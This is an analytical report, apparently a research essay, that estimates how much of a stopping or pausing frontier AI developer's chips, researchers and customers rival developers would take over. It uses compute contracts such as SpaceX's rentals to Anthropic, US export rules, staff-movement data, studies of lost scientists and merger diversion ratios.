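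A developer may also have reserved chips that it has not yet received. Anthropic has arranged for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. It is also planning dedicated data centres under the name Anthropic Direct, for which partners provide the buildings and power and Anthropic leases the chips. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic secures the sites early but puts off committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". If Anthropic gave up its place in the queue, a manufacturer could offer it to another developer. Software is less of an obstacle before production starts, because the factory can often make a different company's design instead. But a rival could not use this capacity to catch up before 2028, when the first chips are due.

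Data centres under construction can change tenants too, if somebody finishes them. Epoch AI describes five that the cloud company Fluidstack is to provide for Anthropic, with 1.43 gigawatts of power for computers. Google has promised conditional support for the loans if Fluidstack stops paying rent, and Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, has made a similar promise for the chips in case Anthropic stops paying. Both companies would lose money if the data centres stood empty, so they would look for another user, and Google could use them itself.

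Projects at an earlier stage might never be built. Cape Fear Advisors reported that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, roughly a quarter of the total, either gave someone a right to terminate or depended on conditions such as a supplier finding finance, a site or a permit. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's agreement with the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. If Anthropic stopped, a lender relying on its rent might withdraw. No other developer would then get that future capacity, and the replacement rate for later years would be lower than an estimate based on Anthropic's orders.

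Whoever took over a frontier developer's computing capacity would have to use it where it is, which limits who could receive it. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, and argues that the government could easily stop a company from taking its chips abroad. Moving chips out of the country counts as an export, which the president can restrict without asking Congress. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier developer uses more than a million.

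### The chips that SpaceX rented to its rivals

In 2026 SpaceX rented Anthropic a large part of the computing power it had built up to develop Grok, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. The companies announced on 6 May that Anthropic would use Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 300 megawatts of capacity (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand*, 2026). By June their agreements covered about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at two sites for $1.25 billion a month, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity came into use. The handover therefore took a couple of months at most.

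The deal then grew, and Anthropic's October filing put the rent at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. Google also rents from SpaceX, at $920 million a month, and Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, reports that it would like more, though the source is the seller. Together, the two frontier developers have taken on about $4 billion a month in rent from a third. That is nearly as much as OpenAI's entire compute budget for 2026, which Epoch AI puts at about $50 billion, or a little over $4 billion a month.

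SpaceX still develops AI. It told investors in May that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II, the newer of its two sites, while renting out capacity at both Colossus II and Colossus (quoted in Willison, 2026). But its priorities had shifted by November. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that the company now makes more than half its money from renting out computing capacity and that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine. Musk warned that renting out the chips might be more profitable than developing new AI with them. This is a partial slowdown in which the developer frees up chips for others, and the known customers are both frontier developers.

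When the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, asked in May whether SpaceX should publish its contracts with Anthropic, SpaceX replied that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage. SpaceX had a reason to say this, since a company must file contracts on which its business substantially depends, and it was arguing that it didn't depend on these. Anthropic's spending is better evidence for the claim. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term capacity that it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. It would not have paid that premium if chips had been idle elsewhere.

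It is harder to tell how much of this went into research. Anthropic said the first deal would let it raise the usage limits on its products, which means serving customers. But using chips in Memphis to serve customers may free other chips for research, so the use of one building is weak evidence of how much research compute grew overall. Some of the later capacity was probably also new, in which case SpaceX gave up part of its growth as well as some of its existing chips. A full accounting would compare Anthropic's and Google's research compute with what they would have had otherwise, and subtract what SpaceX gave up.

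An exit by Anthropic would be a much harder test of the market. Its compute bill of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter is about $39 billion a year, or four-fifths of OpenAI's whole budget for 2026. Anthropic is also the largest known bidder for SpaceX's chips, so its exit would free a great deal of capacity while removing one of the main buyers. Google, OpenAI and Meta might well buy all of that capacity at a lower price, but the SpaceX deals don't prove that they would.

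### How fast new capacity can arrive

If a developer stops or slows but keeps its chips, rivals have to build new capacity to replace it. Anthropic's chips would have drawn about 1.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 if they used power as efficiently as OpenAI's. Matching them with new equipment would take nearly all the capacity of the five Fluidstack data centres. A rival would need finished processors, memory, a building and electricity at the same time, so a delay in any of them would hold up the rest.

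Production begins with fabrication, in which a factory etches circuits onto silicon wafers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most advanced AI processors, including Nvidia's. A new factory generally takes two to three years to build and longer to reach full output. Until then, TSMC can favour one customer over another or make more AI chips and fewer phone processors, but it can't raise total output much. Even an order that starts immediately takes several months to pass through the factory.

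The processors then go through advanced packaging, which joins them to stacks of memory on a shared base so that data can travel quickly between them. Manufacturers can add packaging lines faster than wafer factories. TSMC roughly doubled its advanced packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to do so again in 2025. Extra chips within a year or two are therefore more likely to come from new packaging lines than from new wafer factories, as long as there are enough processors and memory to package.

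The memory is a special kind called high-bandwidth memory, and its makers also produce the ordinary memory in phones and computers. If AI developers pay enough, these manufacturers can produce more memory for them and less for phone makers.

Manufacturers can make more memory for AI by converting more of their production to it, but this takes time. A developer that wanted more memory because a rival had paused would have to persuade a manufacturer to divert some that other customers had already ordered, or wait for the manufacturer to convert more production.

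Power can take longer still. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found that the typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. Data centre developers try to avoid the wait by generating their own electricity, often with gas turbines, but these are also in short supply. GE Vernova, one of the few companies that make large ones, expected to end 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, roughly four years of production at the rate it planned for 2026. A rival that already has a connected site can fill it with chips sooner, but one starting from undeveloped land cannot respond to a pause of six months or even two years.

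Signed contracts do not guarantee that capacity will arrive on time either. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. Amazon had $165 billion of leases that had not yet started. If companies of that size struggle to receive what they have already ordered, they must have little ability to order more at short notice.

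The industry's computing power will keep growing regardless of the pause, but only what rivals add because of it counts as replacement. For at least the first year, that extra capacity is likely to be a small fraction of a large developer's computing power. A rival could add a little by keeping old chips in service longer, paying for faster delivery or outbidding other companies for space in finished data centres. Over three or four years, it could add more by also buying chips from new factories and electricity from new power plants.

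### Chinese developers after the November rule

People who say that another developer would replace an American one that stops often have China in mind. To do so, a Chinese developer would need far more computing power than it has, and American law already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Until recently, Chinese companies could get around the restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in other countries.

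A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts that practice. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading existing restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also extends licence requirements for the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the bureau sees a risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters or parent companies don't need a licence in those five countries.

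The rule affects both transfers and new supply. If an American developer released its chips, the usual export restrictions would make it hard for a Chinese competitor to buy them. The competitor also could not count on renting space in a Malaysian data centre whose customers had moved to the American chips. The same licence requirement would hinder a foreign data centre that wanted to buy new chips for Chinese tenants.

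A Chinese developer that has relied on renting chips abroad may now struggle to maintain its own pace, so it would be poorly placed to also replace the work of a developer that stops or slows. Bessent's prediction that the Chinese won't pause may still be correct, but in terms of chips, their share of any replacement is probably close to zero in the short run.

That could change, because a licence requirement is weaker than a ban, and the government may grant licences or enforce the rule loosely. The rule's effect also depends heavily on how officials interpret "significant". Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei are meanwhile trying to make more chips of their own, though an American developer's exit would not give them any more factories. The rule may even help other American developers replace the one that exits, if chips that would have served Chinese customers abroad go to OpenAI or Google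 instead.

### Estimating the rate for chips

An analyst can bring the pieces together in a short formula:

R_chips = a × b × c + d

Here a is the share of the leaver's computing power that becomes available to others during the period, and b is the share of that released power that frontier rivals obtain. The factor c is 1 if the rivals divide the chips between research and customers as the leaver did, and lower if they use more of them to serve customers. The last term, d, is the new research compute that rivals add because the leaver stopped, as a fraction of what the leaver would have used. In the example with 100 units, a complete release in a scarce market has a = 1, b = 0.8, c = 1 and d = 0, which gives a rate of 0.80. If the rivals instead doubled the share used for customers and so halved the share left for research, c would be 0.5 and the rate would be 0.40.

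Securities filings are the best source for *a* because they show which contracts a developer can leave and when. Anthropic could not give notice on its two SpaceX agreements before January and March 2027, respectively, so with 90 days' notice it would pay for that capacity until April and the end of May. An estimate for the three months after a sudden stop in December should therefore not assume that SpaceX gets its chips back, unless both companies agree to end the agreements early. Private developers don't publish such filings, so an analyst has to guess from their suppliers' filings.

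Data on who owns and uses chips help with b. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The dataset behind that figure, *AI Chip Owners*, tracks ownership, not use, so it shows who would decide where released chips go but not who would run them. Epoch AI separately estimates that the five large American developers together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents in December 2025. That was about two-fifths of the world total, which was just over 15 million according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

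A neutral starting point is to assume that Anthropic's chips would go to other users in proportion to what those users already have. The four remaining developers would then get about 36 per cent of them, so b would be 0.36. But Anthropic has paid a premium for short-term capacity, and both of SpaceX's known tenants are frontier developers. This suggests that frontier developers outbid most other users, which would make b considerably higher. The uncertainty about Google's and Meta's figures has little effect by comparison.

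Rental prices indicate whether computing power is scarce, and so how large d can be. Analysts can work out some of these prices from filings. Under the June terms, Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs, or a little over $5 per GPU per hour, including the building and power. If the rent for the same kind of chip stays level or rises as the chip ages, customers are still short of computing power, and d will be small. If rents fell steeply after a developer left, that would suggest rivals were not rushing to replace it.

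Cloud backlogs, the services that customers have ordered but not yet received, give a rough idea of how many other customers are waiting for chips. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026. Anthropic's own minimum commitment of $110 billion accounts for about 19 per cent of that, and an analyst has to subtract it before estimating the demand for any chips Anthropic might give up. Much of the remainder may be for ordinary cloud services that don't need AI chips.

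## Tracing the researchers and engineers

If a frontier developer closed, its technical staff, unlike its chips, could choose where to go next. Some would join rivals, while others would start companies, take up safety research or leave the field. Those who joined rivals would bring what they know about training frontier models but leave behind their code, tools and many of their colleagues.

### A formula for staff

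Let j be the share of the staff who take up frontier work at rivals, m the months each of them loses in moving, and p their productivity afterwards, as a fraction of what they would have achieved in their old jobs. Over a period of T months, the replacement rate for staff is:

R_staff = j × (1 − m/T) × p + h

The last term, h, covers changes in rivals' hiring of people from outside the developer. It is positive if rivals recruit more of these people because the developer stopped, and negative if the developer's former staff take jobs that rivals would otherwise have given to someone else.

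Suppose that 60 per cent of the staff join rivals, lose four months each and then work at 80 per cent of their old productivity. If h is zero, the rate is 0.32 over one year and 0.43 over three. The rate can be low even when j is high. If every employee joined a rival but lost six months and then worked at half their old productivity, the first-year rate would be only 0.25.

In a slowdown, j counts only the staff who quit because of it. Fortune (2025) reported two-year retention figures from the investment firm SignalFire: 80 per cent at Anthropic, 78 at Google DeepMind, 67 at OpenAI and 64 at Meta. At Anthropic's rate, roughly a tenth of the staff leave each year, or 5 per cent in six months. If a six-month pause tripled that to 15 per cent, only the extra 10 per cent of staff would count. If 60 per cent of those people joined rivals, j would be 0.06.

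Retention in ordinary times is a poor guide to retention during a pause, though. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers care deeply about access to computing power and influence over what a company builds. A company that halts its largest training runs gives its researchers less of both, so departures could more than triple.

### Where people go when they leave

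The most detailed figures on moves between developers come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that 25 per cent of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. The total, 60 per cent, is a reasonable first guess for j.

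The 60 per cent figure could be too high for an exit, because rivals had recruited many of the people who left DeepMind, whereas a closure would also release people whom no rival had approached. It could also be too low, because some of the remaining 40 per cent probably joined other AI companies, such as Microsoft, which also recruits from DeepMind. Zeki relies on public information, so it may miss people, and it leaves out managers and executives. Its data also don't show whether someone who joined Meta works on frontier models.

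Chinese figures are rougher but similar. Nearly 70 technical staff left Seed, the ByteDance unit that builds its main models, within a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Its Chinese source, Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026), adds that a few went to Alibaba and that others started companies, mostly outside general-purpose models. Press counts like these over-represent well-known people, while author lists give a fuller picture of a single team. DeepSeek's report on its V4 model names nearly 300 authors and marks ten core researchers as having left, according to 万 (2026), in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*. But an author list omits anyone who left before the company drew it up, and it does not show where people went.

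Few of an American developer's staff would probably move to a Chinese one. Kahn and Goldman (2026) write in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that Chinese laboratories do not compete for the same pool of people. However, some Chinese-born researchers have returned to China, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes visa delays and political pressure that make it harder for others to stay in the United States. Employees whose visas depend on their jobs would have to find a new employer quickly, which favours large companies that are already hiring.

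People who start new companies may join rivals later. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded, raised about $2 billion in 2025 but lost four co-founders within a year. One went to Meta and three returned to OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman suggest that people leave young laboratories because these can't match the cash that large ones pay, may struggle to get enough chips, and often have no product. An analyst who counted Murati's co-founders a few months after they left OpenAI would have recorded them as founders of a start-up, but a year or two later most of them were back at OpenAI. It is therefore worth estimating j both for the first few months and for two years on.

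### Whether rivals have room for them

Frontier developers have been hiring so fast that they could probably absorb a large competitor's staff. The Information put OpenAI at 770 employees and Anthropic at 300 in late 2023. By May 2026 Anthropic had about 3,000, according to Palazzolo, a reporter there. These totals include salespeople and lawyers, but Zeki's figures for research and engineering staff show similar growth: 152 per cent a year at Anthropic, 97 per cent at OpenAI and 27 per cent at DeepMind. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for every one who left.

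If the ten companies in Zeki's data grew by only 20 per cent a year, they would add about 4,200 people. A developer that released 2,000 researchers and engineers would supply less than six months of that growth. But at that growth rate, rivals would have filled many of the same jobs anyway. If they hire a former Anthropic engineer instead of a good engineer from a bank, they gain only the difference between the two, and h is negative.

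Pay shows how much rivals want the people who are hardest to find. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) recounts offers of hundreds of millions of dollars to the most sought-after researchers in 2025, and Meta reportedly made offers in the billions. Pay had already been rising for years. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records and found that the top 1 per cent of earners in industry made $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, adjusted for inflation. These records are more reliable than reports of offers, but they end before the bidding of 2025 and cover only people who had published.

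The shortage extends beyond star researchers. In China, the pay an ordinary algorithm researcher would accept rose within a year from a little over 1 million yuan to more than 2 million (about $280,000), according to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. Reported pay often includes shares that the employee receives only after several years, so it overstates what a company spends at once.

Job postings could show sooner than headcounts whether rivals were expanding because a competitor had stopped. A jump in openings within weeks of the stop would suggest that h was positive. But one advertisement for a "member of technical staff" may cover many jobs, some advertisements stay up after the company has filled the post, and companies recruit the best-known researchers without advertising.

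### Lost months and lost knowledge

Hiring can be quick when the new employer already knows the person. OpenAI's hiring of three people from Thinking Machines in January 2026 had been under way for "several weeks". By contrast, 智能涌现 reports that ByteDance's founder spent eight months recruiting Wu Yonghui to lead the company's AI work. After a closure, people would not need persuading to leave, so recruiting should take less time, but hundreds would be applying at once.

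The law also affects m, because California voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, while British courts enforce some of them. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had used such agreements to keep some British staff from working for rivals for up to a year. A developer that closed might release its staff from these agreements or stop paying for them.

Productivity after the move depends on what kind of knowledge a person has. 智能涌现 compares training methods to a recipe, which covers the model's size, the mix of data and the tricks that make training work. A full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, so a recruit who knows which experiments failed can save a new employer a lot of money. The article credits Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024, with helping ByteDance advance rapidly in models that handle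 images and video. For someone like that, p may be above 1 for a while, because the new employer learns things its own staff would have taken months to find out.

An engineer who has spent years on one company's training software can't take it to a new employer. Much of the engineer's value depends on that software and on colleagues who know how to use it. Research programmes rely on trust and shared experience, as Axios points out, and frequent departures interrupt them. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an opinion article, argues that building strong institutions does more for science than betting on any one person.

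Former employees also cannot lawfully take everything they know to a new employer. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used internal code names to draw confidential information out of applicants. A developer that stopped because it thought frontier work was dangerous would have reason to bring similar suits. Suits over know-how that people remember would be hard to win, but the risk of being sued might deter rivals from copying code.

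### When a team moves together

A rival can keep more of a team's shared knowledge by hiring many of its members at once. The table lists the best-known cases in AI. Most are several years old and much smaller than a closure would be.

| Case | Who moved or offered to move | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 staff threatened to leave | Microsoft, though almost nobody went |
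| Inflection, March 2024 | Most of about 70 staff | Microsoft |
| Adept, June 2024 | The chief executive and about two-thirds of staff | Amazon |
| Character.AI, August 2024 | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | Google |
| xAI, 2024 to 2026 | Nearly all of Elon Musk's 11 co-founders, separately | Several |
| Google, August 2026 | Chief scientist Jeff Dean and three senior researchers | Discovery Loop, a new company |

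OpenAI's case is the closest in size to a frontier developer's exit. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, Microsoft offered jobs to everyone who wanted to follow him. More than nine-tenths of the staff signed a letter threatening to accept, and Altman was back within five days. The letter shows that j could be very high if a rival offered a whole company the same work under the same leader. But the signers wanted to put pressure on the board, and threatening to leave is easier than leaving. Microsoft also held a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and ran its data centres, so the staff would have left little behind.

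The buyers in 2024 also licensed the technology. Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models, while Amazon obtained a licence from Adept and Google obtained one from Character.AI. A developer that stopped for safety reasons would presumably refuse to sell a licence.

Even with licences, the teams took time to produce anything new. The group from Adept took nine months to release its first product at Amazon, a tool that operates a web browser. Microsoft's AI division, which the Inflection team had joined, did not show a large general-purpose model trained entirely in-house until August 2025, 17 months after the deal. These intervals overstate m, since people do useful work long before a release, and Microsoft had less need to hurry while it could use OpenAI's models. They still suggest that a year is too short to expect full replacement from a team that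 has moved.

Such moves also do not always last. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) reports that Google paid about $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, and that he left for OpenAI less than two years later. People often follow a leader. When the Nobel laureate John Jumper moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026, two colleagues from his protein-structure project, AlphaFold, soon joined him.

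xAI's founders, by contrast, scattered. One returned to OpenAI, another set up an investment firm, a third went into AI for mathematics and a fourth stepped back because of illness. The company, now SpaceXAI, went on training its Grok models without them. Dean's group stayed together but did not join a rival, and Google planned to invest in its company and supply it with computing power, according to 万. If Discovery Loop uses its chips to automate science, the four have left the frontier race only in part.

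### What happened when science lost people

Economists have studied much larger losses of researchers than any in AI. They looked for cases where scientists died, lost their posts or emigrated for reasons unrelated to their colleagues' work, so the loss probably caused any later change in the colleagues' output.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared these scientists' co-authors with similar researchers whose eminent co-author was still alive. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The decline was greatest among those whose research topics were closest to the dead scientist's, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas.

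*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how the same deaths affected whole fields, following the research areas of 452 such scientists. Former collaborators published less in these areas, but other researchers published about 8 per cent more and made up the shortfall within about five years. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were more likely to become highly cited. These researchers had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leading figure in the field. This is evidence for slow replacement, and five years is a very long time in AI.

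The economist Fabian Waldinger studied the Nazi government's dismissal of more than 1,000 academics from German universities, most of them because they were Jewish. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts published about as much whether their departments had lost many scientists or none. Working in the same department as excellent scientists seems to matter much less than writing papers with them.

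Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compared the dismissals with the wartime bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted until 1980. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect disappeared within a few decades. This suggests that research organisations can rebuild their equipment more easily than their staff.

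But a lasting loss to a department is not necessarily a loss to science, because many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) found that American inventors' patents rose by 31 per cent in the fields of chemists who had fled to the United States. A replacement rate for AI concerns the whole industry, so the émigrés' experience is a better guide to a developer's exit than the departments' losses. A developer that closed might never re-form its team, but its former staff could strengthen other developers' teams.

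Whether a country gains from arriving researchers depends on whether it has room for them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, over 300 of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared American mathematicians in fields where Soviet research was strong with those in fields where it was weak. Americans who faced the most competition published less, and some moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for this lost output, with no sign that they greatly increased the total.

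In the formula, j and p were high for the Soviet mathematicians who reached America, but h was negative and cancelled most of the gain. Universities had a fixed number of posts, whereas AI companies have the money to create more but are short of chips. If a developer paused, kept its chips and lost many of its researchers to rivals, those researchers would compete with the rivals' existing staff for time on the same machines.

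### How many people matter most

These estimates are all headcounts, but some researchers contribute far more than others. *notfnofn's shortform* asked LessWrong users how many of the best researchers at the leading AI companies would have to quit to halve the pace of progress over the next year, if the companies could hire replacements immediately. The answers are opinions, some from people who said they had no special knowledge.

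One participant estimated 25 to 1,000 people, later raised the lower end to 100, and called the estimate uninformed. The participant reasoned that the large American laboratories would soon have about 25,000 employees, that the top 1 per cent would be 250 people, and that losing the best 100 of them might be enough. Another estimated 350 to 450, based on a scenario in which AI already writes all the code and only a few hundred researchers still matter at each company. A third attributed most of a laboratory's success to a few dozen people and guessed that each laboratory has about 100 who are very hard to replace. These people are not necessarily famous, and outsiders can seldom tell who they are.

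The participant who gave the most detailed answer addressed a different question, which was what would happen if randomly selected researchers quit and nobody replaced them. The participant estimated that about 15 of every 16 researchers in the field would have to leave for progress to halve, with a plausible range of 85 to 99 per cent. The calculation assumes that growth in computing power drives much of progress regardless of how many researchers leave. If it drives at least half, no loss of researchers could halve the pace. The participant recognised this as a flaw, since somebody has to run the chips.

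The answers are compatible if a small number of people do a large share of the important work. One contributor thought the top researchers were 10 to 50 times as valuable as the weakest in good standing. Recruiters in China make similar claims. One told 智能涌现 that only 200 people in the country could lead the training of a large model from scratch, though recruiters profit when people believe talent is scarce.

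An estimate should therefore weight j by contribution. Suppose that a developer has 1,000 researchers, and that 100 of them do half of its important work. If 90 of the 100 and 450 of the other 900 join rivals, 54 per cent of the researchers have moved, but they did 70 per cent of the work. If the same 450 join rivals but only 30 of the 100 do, because the rest start companies or retire, 48 per cent of the researchers have moved, and they did 40 per cent of the work.

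### Staff who stop for reasons of conscience

Some researchers might refuse to do frontier work for anyone. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices. Several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. Curi reports that more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have backed a petition for "pacing the frontier".

Signing it is weak evidence that a person would turn down a rival's offer. A signer can believe that the whole industry should slow down and still want to work in it until it does. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum proposal, suggests a conditional pledge to address this. Researchers would promise to stop working on AI capabilities, but only if enough others promised the same. They could take leave or stay and do only safety research. If such a pledge took effect at several companies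 together, rivals would lose capabilities staff too, and could end up doing less capabilities work rather than more.

Past departures on principle have sometimes added to frontier development. Anthropic's founders were former OpenAI employees who were reportedly worried that OpenAI was scaling up its models without sufficient safeguards. Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to the website The State of AI. People with such motives may look for a more careful developer before leaving the field. They would have fewer places to go if the developer that stopped was the one they considered most careful.

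The staff may also disagree with the leaders who decide to stop. Anthropic has grown from 300 to 3,000 employees, so at least nine in ten joined after 2023. Axios cites a source who says Amodei worries that new recruits come for the money. Recruits who do would presumably listen to a rival's offer. In a slowdown, moving staff to safety work, as in Irving's plan, might keep some of the others.

A few refusals could still matter if they came from the people who do much of the important work. Suppose that 60 per cent of every group at the developer with 1,000 researchers would normally join rivals. If 50 random researchers refused all frontier work, the share of important work that went to rivals would fall from 0.60 to 0.57. If the 50 came from the 100 who do half of the important work, it would fall to 0.45.

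## Tracing the money and the customers

Rivals have to pay for any chips and staff they take over. When a developer exits, its customers may switch to rivals, and investors may offer those rivals the capital the developer would have raised. A pause frees less money, because the developer keeps its cash and can still sell its existing models. In either case, the money speeds up rivals' research only if a lack of money was slowing it.

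### Where the customers would go

Competition authorities face a similar question when two shops want to merge. If one shop raises its prices and most of the customers it loses go to the other, the merged company can raise prices and still keep most of those customers. The authorities therefore estimate the diversion ratio, the share of customers leaving one supplier who go to a particular rival.

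The simplest method assumes that customers spread themselves over the remaining suppliers in proportion to market share. If the leaver's share is s and rival i has a share s_i, the diversion ratio to that rival is:

D_i = s_i / (1 − s)

Global Competition Review's *Competition analysis in UK local markets* (2018) gives the example of eight shops with equal shares, where the diversion ratio from one shop to any other is one-seventh. That holds only if every lost customer goes to another shop. If some stop buying, the analyst has to multiply the result by the recapture rate, the share of lost sales that rivals pick up. Vassallo uses a model of demand in *The Use of Proportional Market Shares as Estimates of Diversion Ratios* to show that the ratios are much too high when analysts leave this step out.

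Suppose customers spend 100 units a year on AI models, 30 with the developer that leaves and 35, 21 and 14 with its rivals A, B and C. If the departing developer's customers moved all 30 units to the rivals in proportion to market share, A would gain 15, B 9 and C 6. If they instead stopped spending a fifth of the 30 units and moved the rest in the same proportions, the rivals would gain 24 units (12 for A, 7.2 for B and 4.8 for C), and the other 6 would no longer be spent on AI models.

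### Why market shares mislead

The answer depends on which market the shares describe. Among companies that buy AI for coding, Anthropic has a 54 per cent share, OpenAI 21 and Google 11, according to 42neurons' *Enterprise LLM API market share by usage (leading providers)*. But executives at 100 large companies expected OpenAI to get 53 per cent of their spending on models in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18 per cent each. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm behind that survey, owns part of OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. For AI platforms in general, ChatGPT has 50 per cent, Google's Gemini 22 and Claude 10, according to the website Parameter. The table applies the formula to each set of shares, assuming that Anthropic leaves and no sales disappear.

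| Market | To OpenAI | To Google | To others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding by companies | 46% | 24% | 30% |
| Large companies' spending on models | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| AI platforms in general | 56% | 24% | 20% |

The coding figures are probably the best guide for Anthropic. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026), an economist at the corporate card company Ramp, reports that in October 2026 engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

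Even within one market, the formula doesn't account for the divide between open and closed models. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, studied weekly use on OpenRouter from August 2025 to February 2026. When the price of one product rose, other products of the same type (open or closed) gained about 15 times as much use, in percentage terms, as products of the other type, with a statistical range of 10 to 49. Lisk had to assume that OpenRouter handled half of the potential market. The ratio barely changed when the assumed share was two-thirds, but became unstable at two-fifths.

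Suppose C sells open models, while A, B and the leaver sell closed ones. If the analyst multiplies A's and B's shares by 15 before dividing up the 24 units, A gets about 14.8, B about 8.9 and C less than half a unit. This is a rough use of Lisk's result, because the people who leave over a small price rise are the least attached to a product, while an exit also moves the most loyal customers, some of whom may have no close second choice.

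Customers who switch to an open model may spend much less for the same work. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average. If C charged a sixth of the leaver's price, work that had brought the leaver 4.8 units of revenue would bring C only 0.8. Merger analysts account for such price differences by calculating separate ratios for sales volume and revenue. In an example from the consultancy Oxera (2018), product A loses 100 sales at €3 and product B gains 30 at €2, so B gains 30 per cent of the lost sales but only 20 per cent of the lost revenue. Part of the revenue from open models would also go to the companies that host them rather than the developers that trained them.

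### How quickly they would move

Many customers already have an account with a rival. In October, 44.8 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 56.8 per cent paid for AI of any kind, according to Kharazian's figures. At least 28.6 per cent must therefore have paid both, which is nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers. Kharazian had earlier measured an overlap of only 16 per cent in *Anthropic's breakout month*.

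Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models gave more than 90 per cent of their use to one of them. If they lost that model, these firms would not have to negotiate with a new supplier, but they would still have to move and test most of their work. Little in their contracts would delay them, though. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with limited or no notice. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that the initial surge in use of three popular new models on OpenRouter levelled off within a few weeks for each model. A change of supplier could be just as quick if rivals had enough chips to serve the new customers.

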